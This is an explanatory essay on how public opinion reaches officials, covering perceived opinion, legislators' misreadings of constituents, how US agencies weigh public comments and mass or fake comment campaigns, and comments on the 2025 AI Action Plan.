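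Noelle-Neumann's theory is probably most mistaken about whose disapproval matters. She stressed the anonymous public, as the mass media portray it, but people who feel outnumbered hold back more in front of those close to them than in front of strangers. *Family, friends and taxi drivers in hybrid networks* (Eilders, Gerads and colleagues, 2022) cites Matthes and colleagues' explanation that strangers may disagree with us more often, but we have less to lose by annoying them.

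*Self-Censorship and the Spiral of Silence*, an essay published by Middle Tennessee State University, describes a 2022 survey of about 1,500 Americans in which more people worried about speaking out in their community (62%) than about expressing their views to their immediate family (45%). This is compatible with the meta-analysis because the survey counted how many people worry at all, while the meta-analysis measured how much people's willingness to speak depends on whether they think others agree.

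The silencing effect should be strongest for an issue like a planned data center, because residents see the site every day and discuss it with neighbors. Someone who would welcome the jobs may say nothing on a street full of protest signs. The local council would then overestimate the opposition, although Gallup's figures suggest that opponents are usually the majority anyway. The evidence predicts a weaker effect on people who worry that AI might one day escape human control, because they don't encounter that issue directly in daily life. They may be quiet mainly because other things matter more to them.

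### Pluralistic ignorance

*Pluralistic ignorance* is a mistake that many people share about what most others believe. It can occur without silence, since a majority that talks freely may still think it is a minority because of what it sees on television. People may also keep quiet without making this mistake, because they correctly believe they are outnumbered.

Climate policy is a well-measured case of people underestimating public support. In *Americans experience a false social reality*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans in 2021 to estimate the percentage of the public that supported various policies, then compared the answers with polls from the same year that had described the policies in the same words. About 67% of Americans supported a carbon tax that pays for cuts in other taxes, but the average guess was 37%. Support for building wind and solar power on public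 land was 80%, and the average guess was 43%. On each question, between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low.

Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the underestimates. People who have no idea often answer 50%, and many respondents did, but many others answered about 25%. Very conservative and very liberal people both underestimated support, by about 33 and 22 points respectively. People with doctorates did hardly better than people who had not finished high school, and respondents were just as wrong about their own state as about the country.

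Sparkman and colleagues tested several possible causes. People tend to assume that others share their views, which would explain why conservatives made larger errors. Local surroundings and news habits also mattered, but not much. The average error was 25.5 points in the states that voted most strongly for Joe Biden in 2020 and 28.1 in those that voted most strongly for Donald Trump. People may also be slow to notice when opinion changes. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not measure whether supporters of climate policy kept quiet, so the study can't show that silence caused the errors.

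Even so, such a mistake could weaken a majority. People who think few others agree with them have less reason to raise a subject or join a campaign, which worsens Olson's problem of organizing a large group. It would help to find out whether the two-thirds of Americans who want more AI regulation know how many others agree with them.

### What politicians think their constituents want

Elected officials have more reason than most people to know what the public thinks. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) asked American state legislators, and candidates for state legislatures, what percentage of people in their district would agree with certain policies. They collected 3,765 surveys in 2012 and 2014, covering nine issues, and compared the guesses with results from a very large national opinion survey. The table shows five of the issues,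 with the error calculated as the average guess minus actual support, in percentage points.

| Policy | Actual support | Average guess | Democrats' error | Republicans' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −32 | −42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −13 | −26 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −2 | −15 |
| Letting police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% | +8 | +18 |
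| Abolishing all federal welfare programs | 9% | 32% | +16 | +30 |

Politicians in both parties thought their districts were more conservative than the districts were. The one exception was that Democrats slightly underestimated support for letting employers with religious objections refuse to cover birth control. Republicans made larger errors than Democrats on every issue.

Politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal guesses, but most guesses were still too far to the right. Because most errors leaned the same way, they don't cancel out across a legislature. The errors were about as large among sitting legislators and in closely contested districts, and they persisted when the researchers counted only the opinions of people who had voted. In some districts, both parties' candidates answered and gave different figures for the same people, so at least one must have been wrong.

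The largest error was on background checks, the policy that failed in the Senate in 2013. President Obama blamed the opponents' greater focus on the issue, but if senators misread opinion as badly as state politicians did, some may not have known that they were siding with a minority. A poll gives a senator little reason to change position if they already know that 90% of voters support a measure but expect few of them to act on it, while a senator who thinks support is below half might well change position after seeing one. Broockman and Skovron cite an experiment by Butler and Nickerson (2011) in which legislators who received polling from their own districts voted more in line with it, so mistakes about opinion seem to affect some votes.

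Congressional aides also make mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of the top policy aides in House and Senate offices about five issues. The survey received 101 replies from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. The aides who replied resembled congressional staff in most respects, although 54% worked for Democrats, compared with 43% of all senior aides.

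Support for background checks ranged from 73% to 95% across congressional districts, but 91% of the congressional aides underestimated it in their own district or state. For limits on carbon dioxide emissions, 78% underestimated support. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Within each party, aides whose constituents supported a policy more strongly did not usually give higher estimates. Working for a member in a tight race also made little difference.

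### Does contact from active groups explain the errors?

Broockman and Skovron think politicians overestimate how conservative their constituents are partly because conservatives contact them more. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. They were especially active in districts with Republican representatives, where they made up 50% of residents but 62% of those who had made contact. On gun policy, 21% of gun owners had contacted an official, compared with 12% of other people. Among members of the National Rifle Association, 46% had. Comparable surveys from 1980 to 1992 showed no gap between the parties in contacting representatives, and older studies, though limited, did not find that politicians consistently overestimated their constituents' conservatism.

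The researchers call this explanation tentative. They had no data on who contacts state politicians, so they relied on contact with Congress. The imbalance between the parties also looks too small to account for the errors by itself. If Republicans and Democrats differed by as much as 50 points on a policy, raising the Republican share from 50% to 62% would shift the average opinion a politician hears by only 6 points. Republican politicians' errors on guns were 26 and 42 points. Contact could explain more of the error if the people who write are also more extreme than others in their party, as Claassen and Nicholson found for members of the National Rifle Association.

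Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' follow-up interviews with 18 of the aides give more direct evidence of how contact reaches decisions. The aides said that offices typically log every call, email, letter and fax in a database, along with its subject and position. Staff use the totals when they recommend how to vote, and review the week's most frequent subjects when the office sets its priorities. More than 80% of the aides in the survey rated constituents' opinions or messages as very or extremely important to their advice. So most of them were trying to represent the public, but their information came from people who got in touch.

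Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups, compared with liberal and mass-membership groups, made larger errors in guessing public opinion. This is a correlation, and offices that already lean toward business may choose to meet such groups. The survey also contained two experiments. In one, aides read letters from either a business or ordinary constituents, and were more likely to regard the business's letter as representative of constituents' views. The other was a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list apply to them without saying which, so that they can admit to something embarrassing. The researchers estimated that about 45% of aides had changed their mind about legislation after a group donated to their boss's campaign. With only 101 respondents, that estimate is rough. Neither experiment measured whether contact made an aide's guesses about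 public opinion worse.

Another explanation is that officials assume the public agrees with them. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that aides whose own opinions differed from their constituents' made larger errors, and the answers on health care fit this pattern well. In *Elites Misperceive the Public*, an interview published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, a researcher reports that this tendency was large and persistent among political elites. It was no stronger among elites who placed more trust in partisan sources of information. The interviewer notes that the study found less support for a general conservative error. Officials who project their own views would misread the public even if no organized group called them. The two explanations are compatible, and the studies do not show how much each contributes.

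None of these surveys asked officials about AI, but the way congressional offices count messages suggests which opinions they would notice. A planned data center can bring in hundreds of calls in a week, all making the same demand about the same project. Someone who is mildly worried that companies are losing control of AI may have no particular bill or project in mind, and so no obvious reason to call. An office could therefore record many messages about data centers and almost none about keeping AI under human control, even though eight in ten adults told Labow's pollsters that the government should make human control a priority.

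## How do regulators read public comments?

Congressional offices count the messages they receive, but staff at agencies that write rules mostly look for points that need an answer. They need to answer each point only once, even if 50,000 people raise it. Organized groups can still have an advantage, but it comes more from knowing how to write comments that need an answer than from the number of people who send them.

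Agencies sometimes issue a final rule without proposing it first, so the public does not get the chance to comment. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, looked for such rules at six American agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy, during the first six months of President Trump's second term.

### A comment's path through an agency

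When an agency does ask for comments, each one goes through roughly the same steps:

1. *Posting.* Most agencies collect comments through the website Regulations.gov and put them in the rule's docket. Some run their own systems, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet companies.
2. *Removing duplicates.* The EPA runs software that compares the texts, much as a plagiarism checker does. When it finds a *mass comment campaign*, meaning identical or nearly identical letters that an organization wrote and its supporters sent in, the agency posts one copy and states how many people sent it.
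3. *Sorting by issue.* Staff split long comments into separate points and group each point with similar ones from other people.
4. *Responding.* The agency summarizes each issue and answers it, either in the introduction to the final rule or in a separate document.
5. *Revising.* The agency changes the text of the rule, or explains why it will not.

An EPA decision from 2017 illustrates the fourth step. Petitioners had asked the agency to make fuel blenders and other companies further down the supply chain, instead of refiners and importers, responsible for meeting renewable fuel targets. The EPA answered their arguments one at a time. For instance, it replied that the petitioners had not shown that the change would make the program work better, and that one of the proposed groups did not fit the wording of the statute.

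Agencies change much of a rule's text between the proposed and final versions. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest dataset on American rulemaking so far, with 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used language models to split rules into single provisions, such as one duty or one exception, and compared the proposed and final versions of nearly 7,000 rules. About 49% of the proposed provisions survived unchanged, 8% survived in a different form and 43% disappeared. These figures don't show how many of the changes comments caused, since agencies also change rules because of new data, White House review or a new president.

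### Why agencies answer arguments and not tallies

A court reviewing a rule asks whether the evidence in the docket supports the agency's reasons. If one comment shows an error in a cost estimate, 100,000 copies of it add no further evidence of that error. In 1978, the Supreme Court held that an agency's failure to consider a comment matters only if the comment is material to the decision.

*Policy Influence*, a chapter by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, quotes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's reply to several letter-writing campaigns. The bureau said that a rough count of comments for and against might show how interested the public was, but that it had to decide based on the facts and the law.

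Commenters can also put studies and data into the docket and later use them to challenge the decision in court (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, *Rulemaking in the Shade*, 2011). An agency therefore has good reason to answer a long comment from a trade association's lawyers carefully, even if nobody else agrees with it.

Agencies often reply to comments in detail without agreeing with them. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, examined 708 issues raised by commenters about 12 major rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies gave their longest replies to objections about a rule's legal basis but agreed with only 14% of them, compared with 54% of requests to clarify the wording. Tran and colleagues describe a similar result from Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies'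 citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love concludes that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide.

Tran and colleagues also report a 2024 survey by Topazian, McGinty and Hearne, in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Former officials may describe their work as more evidence-based than it was, but their answers are consistent with what the other studies found in the rules themselves.

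### What a form letter says about intensity

In Hill's model of elections, political action reveals how much people care because they have to give something up to do it. Adding a name to a prepared letter takes about a minute, whether someone cares a little or a great deal, so the letter shows little about how much each signer cares.

The total number of comments is hard to interpret, too. Suppose one group emails 2 million people and 5% send its letter, while another emails 100,000 and 50% do. The agency receives 100,000 letters from the first group and 50,000 from the second. The second group's supporters almost certainly care more, but the agency can't tell, because it doesn't know how many people each group asked.

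Judge-Lord thinks comment campaigns still carry some information. An organization has to spend money and staff time on a campaign, which shows that the organization itself is serious. People who already care are also cheaper to mobilize, so an unusually large response for the money suggests strong feeling. But officials would need to know what the campaign cost to draw that conclusion.

Most mass comment campaigns are much smaller than the famous ones. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) reports that campaigns aimed at the EPA brought in 10,487 letters on average, but the median was 408. The average letter was 223 words long. Spangher and colleagues found about 98,000 identical letters in their largest group, which concerned a 2017 review of national monuments.

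Industry groups lobby the EPA far more often than advocacy groups do, but advocacy groups run more and larger comment campaigns. In Brookings' *More than spam?*, the political scientist Rachel Potter studied 359 rules that the EPA proposed between 2007 and 2014, 57 of which drew at least one campaign. Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry, and theirs were more than twice as large on average. Only a quarter of the advocacy campaigns mentioned a specific part of the rule, compared with 45% of the industry ones. The rest made general appeals such as "I value clean air," which give the EPA nothing specific to act on when it chooses, say, a monitoring schedule.

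### Do campaigns change the text of rules?

In *Lost in the flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022) compared 1,049 mass comment campaigns with other comments on 22 EPA rules. They checked how the agency responded to each, and whether the final rule moved in the direction commenters wanted on five points: who the rule covered, which substances it covered, how strict its standards were, when it took effect, and what monitoring it required. An early analysis of 21 of the rules, described by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, included 720 campaigns and 417 comments from companies and organizations.

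| | Mass comment campaigns | Comments from companies and organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of times the EPA referred to each | 3 | 14 |
| Agreement between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The EPA acknowledged comment campaigns about as often as other comments, but discussed them much less and made fewer of the changes they asked for. The published version reached the same conclusion. The difference may not be entirely because the letters were short and similar. Most campaigns by supporters of regulation asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies often asked for lighter requirements or later deadlines, and an agency may find it easier to move a deadline than to tighten a standard. The researchers do not claim that the comments caused the changes.

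Shapiro's study is less affected by this problem because it covers many kinds of requests at seven agencies. Agencies were no more likely to change a rule when several commenters raised the same issue than when only one did, although they wrote longer replies. The study doesn't separate issues raised by a handful of people from those raised by thousands.

Judge-Lord objects to comparing form letters with technical comments, because the same organization often sends both. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has lawyers who write long comments and a digital team that collects signatures. Judge-Lord would instead test whether the lawyers succeed more often when signatures accompany their comments.

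To run that test, Judge-Lord took a random sample of 31 rules with a mass campaign and added 45 rules on which the same organizations had commented without one. Assistants read the comments, grouped the organizations into 256 coalitions (some with only one member), and scored how far each coalition got what it wanted. Scores ran from −2, meaning that the rule moved the opposite way, to 2, meaning that the agency made most of the changes the coalition wanted. The scores depended little on volume. For example, a coalition of fifteen environmental groups gathered almost 944,000 comments on a rule about which waters the Clean Water Act protects, and scored 1. A coalition of three environmental groups also scored 1 on a rule about fine particles in the air, without a campaign.

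Across the sample, campaigns did not help. After adjusting for the agency, the president, the size of the coalition and its position on the rule, public-interest coalitions with a campaign scored about one point lower than those without. Coalitions that mainly represented private interests, most of them led by businesses, scored about half a point higher with a campaign, but that difference could easily be chance. Judge-Lord found the same pattern when he compared each organization only with itself on other rules.

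Letters probably do not make agencies less sympathetic. More likely, advocacy groups campaign hardest when they expect to lose, or campaign partly to recruit members and raise money. Agencies may also expect a campaign and adjust the proposal before publishing it, which this method would miss. The sample also includes only rules that agencies finished, so it leaves out any campaign that persuaded an agency to drop a rule.

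Agreeing with the agency was the best predictor of success. Coalitions that supported the proposed rule scored about 1.5 points higher than those that opposed it. This helps explain why campaigns sometimes look more powerful than they are. More than half of the campaigns in Potter's study asked the EPA to finalize the rule as proposed, and an agency that finalizes its rule unchanged will appear to have listened to them.

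*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that agencies appeared to alter their final rules to suit business commenters, but not other interest groups. Judge-Lord found no such advantage for business-led coalitions. Both results may be right, because Judge-Lord's sample consists largely of contentious rules with many comments, while the earlier study covered quieter ones. Companies may be the only commenters on rules the public never hears about.

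### Do campaigns work through elected officials?

A campaign that fails to persuade an agency could still matter if it changes what members of Congress do. Congress controls agencies' budgets and can overturn rules, so officials pay attention to its members. Judge-Lord gives the example of the Do Not Call rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed under President George W. Bush to limit telemarketing. Officials expected the industry's allies in Congress to block it. Thousands of people then wrote in to support the rule, and officials later said the response had "scared off" those members. Congress passed a law backing the rule the following year.

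In terms of Hill's model, politicians had probably assumed that the majority who disliked telemarketing calls did not care enough to vote on the issue, and the comments made them less sure. The FTC had the opposite experience with its proposed rules on funeral homes and used cars. Members of Congress discovered how many undertakers and car dealers lived in their districts, and made the agency back down.

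Agencies also cite comment totals when they talk to politicians. In 2015, the head of the EPA told the Senate that more than 87% of over a million comments supported the agency's proposal on protected waters. An earlier draft of *Lost in the Flood?* notes that about 90% of the comments on that rule came from mass campaigns. The percentage could not have justified the rule in court, but the agency could use it to defend the rule against hostile senators, a use Potter calls political cover.

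Judge-Lord looked for the same effect in the data. Rules with more mass comments did attract more comments from members of Congress, with a rank correlation of 0.24 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This doesn't show that the mass comments brought the legislators in, since commenters and legislators might both respond to the same news. The evidence that legislators' involvement helps a coalition is weaker still. According to the chapter's abstract, coalitions do better when they mobilize more legislators, but in the chapter's regression each additional legislator raised a coalition's score by only 0.008 points, with a margin of error several times larger. The estimated effect of campaigns through Congress was slightly negative and could be due to chance.

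The evidence for indirect influence consists mainly of individual cases, which may be unusual but are consistent with one another. A campaign seems most useful when the agency already wants to act, the public broadly agrees, and the main obstacle is a group of politicians who think the public isn't paying attention. It is much less likely to add a new demand to a rule.

### Why so many comments seem to succeed in DOCKET

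Spangher and colleagues are more optimistic than most earlier researchers. They conclude that agencies broadly respond to the public and that comment periods bring in far more specific and expert material than critics assume.

The share of comments that receive a response depends on which comments are counted. Spangher and colleagues linked about 18% of all comments to an agency response. In a subset of 558 rules that drew substantive comments, the rate was 54% for comments that addressed an identifiable provision and 6.5% for all comments. Across agencies, the share of distinct comments with a response ranged from 27% to 87%. When agencies responded, they agreed with 25% of the comments, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. In most other cases, they acknowledged the comment without taking a side, or their position was unclear.

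To measure how much comments influenced the wording of final rules, the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs, each with a comment and a related provision. A language model judged whether the agency had used the commenter's language.

| Outcome | Provisions changed after the proposal | Provisions added after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Agency adopted the commenter's wording | 10.8% | 26% |
| Agency addressed the concern in its own words | 11.8% | 32% |

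A person checked a sample of these judgments and confirmed 80% of the cases of adopted wording. The high rates do not conflict with the weak results for campaigns, for three reasons.

Spangher and colleagues count a group of nearly identical letters as a single comment in their dataset. Suppose a proposal receives 50,000 copies of a letter reading "Protect our rivers" and 20 separate technical comments, and the agency borrows wording from six of the technical ones. The agency used 6 of 21 comments, or 29%, if the copies count as one comment, and 6 of 50,020, or about 0.01%, if each copy counts separately. Both figures are correct, and neither is evidence that the 50,000 letters had any effect.

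The sample also contains only comments that the researchers had already matched to a provision the agency changed or added, so it is unlikely to include letters that mention no provision or comments on the many provisions that stayed the same. The figures therefore do not measure the chance that an ordinary comment will affect a rule. The researchers also have not yet run the matching on the 30.6 million comments, out of 42.3 million, that went to the FCC.

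Finally, an agency can borrow a commenter's words without doing what the commenter wants. In one of the dataset's clearest examples of adopted wording, a commenter pointed out that a block of restricted airspace would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, and argued that temporary flight restrictions would therefore suit private pilots better. The Federal Aviation Administration kept the restricted area but limited its use to 36 days a year, which was useful to the commenter but not the main request. The figure may also have originated in the agency's own description of its plans, rather than with the commenter.

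Allowing for these differences, the studies agree fairly well. Shapiro found that agencies made some change on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Love's result implies that about a third of citations came with a change to the text, and Spangher and colleagues found full or partial agreement in 36% of responses. When an agency engages with a specific point, it seems to accept at least part of it between a third and two-fifths of the time. Agencies rarely engage with form letters this way because the letters seldom contain a specific point.

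### Information capture

If specific points persuade regulators, people who can afford to produce them have an advantage. In a 2010 article, the law professor Wendy Wagner called the extreme version *information capture*, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. The agency has to consider all of it, since a court may overturn the rule if staff miss something important. A company loses little by sending too much. Each extra study takes up staff time and makes the docket harder for others to follow, and groups with less money eventually stop trying to keep up.

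An agency might spend years on the objections of a few firms while leaving a larger risk unaddressed. This would distort regulation, but hardly anyone outside the industry would notice.

Spangher and colleagues argue that their data confirm Wagner's theory. They sorted the claims in comments by main concern and compared seven types of commenter. The table combines some of their categories and leaves out the smaller ones, so the rows do not add up to 100%.

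| Commenter | Economic | Legal | Scientific or technical | Health, safety or environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 63% | 6% | 15% | 10% |
| Law firms | 13% | 67% | 5% | 5% |
| Expert organizations | 25% | 7% | 14% | 38% |
| Labor unions | 30% | 3% | 1% | 46% |
| Advocacy groups | 10% | 9% | 3% | 56% |
| Individuals | 7% | 5% | 0.2% | 56% |

Companies and their lawyers mostly write about what agencies must address. Agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, so they need to deal with economic arguments, and courts make them deal with legal ones. In the combined figures, more than half of individuals' claims are about harm to health, safety or the environment, the same share as for advocacy groups. Individuals therefore look less scattered than Spangher and colleagues suggest, who describe them as spread across all the topics in a way that dilutes their influence.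 Individuals differ from industry mainly in how seldom they make economic, legal or technical arguments, which make up about 12% of their claims and 84% of industry's.

These differences are consistent with information capture but do not establish it, because they show what each group writes about, not whether agencies lose control of their decisions. Love found that agencies often cite well-resourced groups and then reject what they ask for, which suggests that many agencies keep control. Tran and colleagues found little evidence that comments alone lead to information capture in proceedings about AI. However, none of these datasets record the other ways companies can supply information, such as meetings before an agency publishes its proposal.

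### The case for taking lay comments seriously

The legal scholar Nina Mendelson argued in 2011 that agencies should give more weight to what ordinary people say they want. She set out the argument and answered some critics in a later essay in The Regulatory Review, *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*.

Mendelson points out that the Administrative Procedure Act lets people submit "data, views, or arguments," so an agency can't lawfully ignore a comment because it contains only views. Many rules also depend on value judgments that data can't settle, such as how to divide public land between hiking and mining, or whether wheelchair users should have an accessible bathroom nearby. People's views are evidence of what matters most in these decisions, and an engineer's views are not obviously better than anyone else's.

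Critics reply that rulemaking is not a vote. Mendelson agrees but calls the point a red herring, since nobody proposes to decide rules by counting comments. Agencies must consider the factors the statute lists, and public preferences are only one of them. It also doesn't matter that someone else drafted a commenter's letter, because companies pay lawyers to write their comments and nobody doubts that those comments express the companies' views.

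Mendelson sees large numbers of comments as a reason for the agency to investigate, since they may reveal resistance that officials had not expected, or a widespread mistake. In the 1990s, many people wrote to the Department of Transportation asking to switch off the airbags in their cars, largely because of unfounded fears about the danger. Instead of simply agreeing, the department held focus groups, concluded that better information would help people more, and ran a public information campaign. Mendelson thinks agencies should at least answer such comments briefly, and criticizes the National Park Service for failing to do so. It received thousands of comments against allowing jet skis on certain waters, but did not discuss the general objection when it announced its rule.

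The argument's main weakness is that commenters are not typical of the public. Well-off people and strong partisans are more likely to speak up, and an organization can choose whom to email. An agency can learn from comments that some people feel strongly, but not how many others agree with them. It would learn more about that from a survey. Mendelson's advice to investigate and reply avoids most of this difficulty, because it doesn't require the agency to treat commenters as representative. But following this advice won't alert an agency to a danger the public hasn't noticed, since nobody will write in about it.

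### Faked comments and AI-written ones

All these arguments assume that the people named on the comments sent them. In 2017, the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down particular websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

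Both sides of the net neutrality debate submitted fake comments. A campaign against net neutrality, funded by the broadband industry, paid marketing companies to find supporters, and those companies submitted 8.5 million comments in people's names without their consent. They also sent more than half a million fake letters to Congress. A 19-year-old college student used automated software to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favor of net neutrality under made-up names.

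The fake comments probably had little effect on the text of the FCC's decision. The agency cited individual comments by number, which is unusual, and a later study by Cassandra Handan-Nader found only about 1,200 links between its responses and particular comments. The FCC responded to arguments, so millions of copies of the same few sentences gave it almost nothing more to answer. But the fakes made the comment totals useless as a measure of public opinion. They could also have misled members of Congress, whose offices count letters.

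Language models make fake comments and form letters harder to detect, because the software that finds campaigns looks for shared text and a model can word the same demand in 20,000 different ways. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their method would count reworded letters as separate comments and that they did not try to identify text written by AI. Their figures for distinct comments may therefore already be too high.

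In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that at least 20,000 comments opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for advocacy campaigns. When the district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the district.

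The report does not show that the comments decided the vote, and some of the senders may have fully agreed with what was sent in their names. But most of the board's members are local elected officials, who have more reason than an agency's lawyers to care how many people seem angry. Faking the number of comments is therefore more dangerous before this board than in a federal docket.

AI could also make it easier to write the kind of comment that agencies take seriously. A residents' group that can't afford a law firm can now produce a detailed objection to a cost estimate, which would reduce the advantage that Wagner describes. But a company can use the same tools to produce a thousand such objections, and agency staff would have to read enough of each to tell whether it deserved an answer.

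## What did public comments on AI policy change?

Agencies answer comments on a proposed rule partly because they may have to defend the rule in court, but officials who only ask for ideas don't face that pressure. In early 2025, the White House issued this kind of request for information, asking what a national AI plan should include.

### The AI Action Plan request

On January 23, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public input on February 6 and took comments until March 15. It published 10,068 of them in April, and the plan was released on July 23.

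Individuals sent 9,313 of the comments, about 93%, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. About 95% of the individuals' comments concerned copyright, and many of those focused on artists. AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of text, images and music, often without the creators' permission. More than 90% of the individuals' comments were extremely short, negative in tone and without policy substance, and about 40% were anonymous or signed with an obvious pseudonym.

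Working artists are a good example of an issue public because they are a small part of the population and many believe their income is at stake. It is harder to tell how many wrote on their own initiative. NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments through its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, removed duplicates before publishing the file, so nobody can use it to measure the size of a letter-writing campaign. Some commenters in AI proceedings have used templates. Tran and colleagues reproduce two comments, one from an animator and one from the owner of a small business serving the entertainment industry, that complain in almost the same words about Google, OpenAI and copyright law.

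Individuals' comments about copyright made up about 88% of all comments, so copyright would have dominated the plan if officials had counted comments as votes. But most individuals didn't suggest anything specific that the drafters could adopt, so organizations' requests are a more useful test of whether comments changed the plan.

### Three analyses of the same comments

Three groups analyzed the comments, two of them before the plan existed. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted the commenters by type and by outlook on AI. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the comments with the finished plan.

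| | IFP | Carvão and colleagues | IAPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2025 | June 2025 | After the plan came out in July 2025 |
| Method | Used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations and sort them into 20 topics | Used AI to classify every comment, and read 45 closely | Compared common requests with the text of the plan |
| Organizations counted | 721 | 16 large technology companies, 249 smaller ones and investors, and an unstated number within "civil society" | 755 |
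| Treatment of individuals | Counted, then set aside | Included in "civil society" | Mainly set aside |

The gap between 721 and 755 organizations matters little. The IAPP's figure of 755 equals the 10,068 total comments minus the 9,313 from individuals. IFP used 34 fewer, selecting the 721 organizational comments that seemed most likely to contain substantive policy ideas.

Carvão and colleagues' categories are a bigger problem for anyone asking whether industry got its way. They placed 9,318 comments in "civil society." That figure resembles IFP's count of individuals only by coincidence, because it also includes universities, advocacy groups, trade associations and companies outside the technology sector. PepsiCo, JPMorgan Chase and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce are therefore in the same category as the artists. The close reading avoids some of this confusion by grouping industry associations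 separately.

The analysts also disagreed about which comments were worth reading. IFP considered more than 8,000 of the individuals' comments non-substantive, while Carvão and colleagues at Harvard discarded only 485 comments from the entire file. IFP looked for ideas that officials could use, whereas the Harvard team looked for an opinion on AI policy. A one-line demand to stop training AI on stolen art would probably meet the Harvard standard but not IFP's. The Harvard team still excluded some strongly felt comments, including a plea for data centers in Utah and one that dismissed AI as a scam.

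All the AI-based sorting introduces some error. When Carvão and colleagues ran two language models on the comments, the models agreed on the type of sender about 99% of the time and on the sender's outlook about 85%. The researchers then refined the models' instructions and corrected some mistakes by hand. The broad contrasts are reliable, but small differences in outlook between groups are not.

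### What the plan included and left out

The IAPP's comparison covers the requests that came up most often among the 755 organizations. The table lists its main findings.

| Subject | Support among organizations | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and job training | Very common | Included |
| Data centers and electricity supply | Common | Included, with faster permits and weaker environmental rules than commenters had suggested |
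| A continuing role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Common | Included, but with orders to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk |
| Copyright | Common, with some on each side | Absent |
| A national privacy law | Common | Absent |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses of AI | Common, even among some who wanted light regulation | Absent, apart from support for testing and for research on how AI systems work |
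| Ending "woke AI" | A few | A top priority |

The plan is only advice, but on the day it came out the president signed three orders that bind federal agencies. They dealt with "woke AI" in government, permits for data centers and exports of American AI technology. One of them put into effect an idea that few organizations had raised, and none concerned copyright.

Officials may have left out copyright and privacy because both would largely be matters for Congress and the courts. The IAPP notes that the plan contains no legislative priorities. The omission of copyright can't have been an oversight, because President Trump argued in a speech announcing the plan that enforcing copyright too strictly would hold back innovation. But the White House had not mentioned copyright when it published the comments in April. Its announcement listed chip manufacturing, supply chains, model development,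 workforce training and scientific research.

The same explanation works less well for high-risk uses. For example, an order that tells agencies which kinds of AI they may buy could also set safeguards for the AI they use to screen benefit claims. The administration could have responded to some of these requests without Congress, and it seems to have chosen not to.

Judged by majority opinion, the plan's omission of safeguards is harder to defend than its omission of copyright, since polls show that most Americans want more regulation of AI. The result is mixed when judged by expected harm, because individuals' loudest demand did not crowd out attention to severe risks, but organizations' requests for safeguards also had little effect. IFP found 605 recommendations about gathering evidence of AI's risks, such as standard tests and systems for reporting incidents. The plan's support for testing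 partly meets them.

### Did industry's comments influence the plan?

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to identify the topics each type of commenter raised and compared them with the topics in the plan. The plan mostly matched the private sector's concerns about security, policy and the development of AI. Individuals' concerns about AI's effects on life were less prominent in it.

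That finding fits the idea that companies influenced the plan, but it fits other explanations equally well. Companies and the administration already agreed on so much that the plan might have overlapped just as much with companies' concerns if nobody had commented.

The timing gives some support to this second explanation. When NITRD asked for comments, it said the plan would identify actions to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI and to keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. The January order had set the goal of dominance two weeks earlier and called for AI systems free of ideological bias. These aims are enough to explain why the plan favored data centers and opposed "woke AI," whatever the comments contained. Potential commenters could also infer from them which arguments were likely to succeed, so some companies may have written their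 comments to suit the administration.

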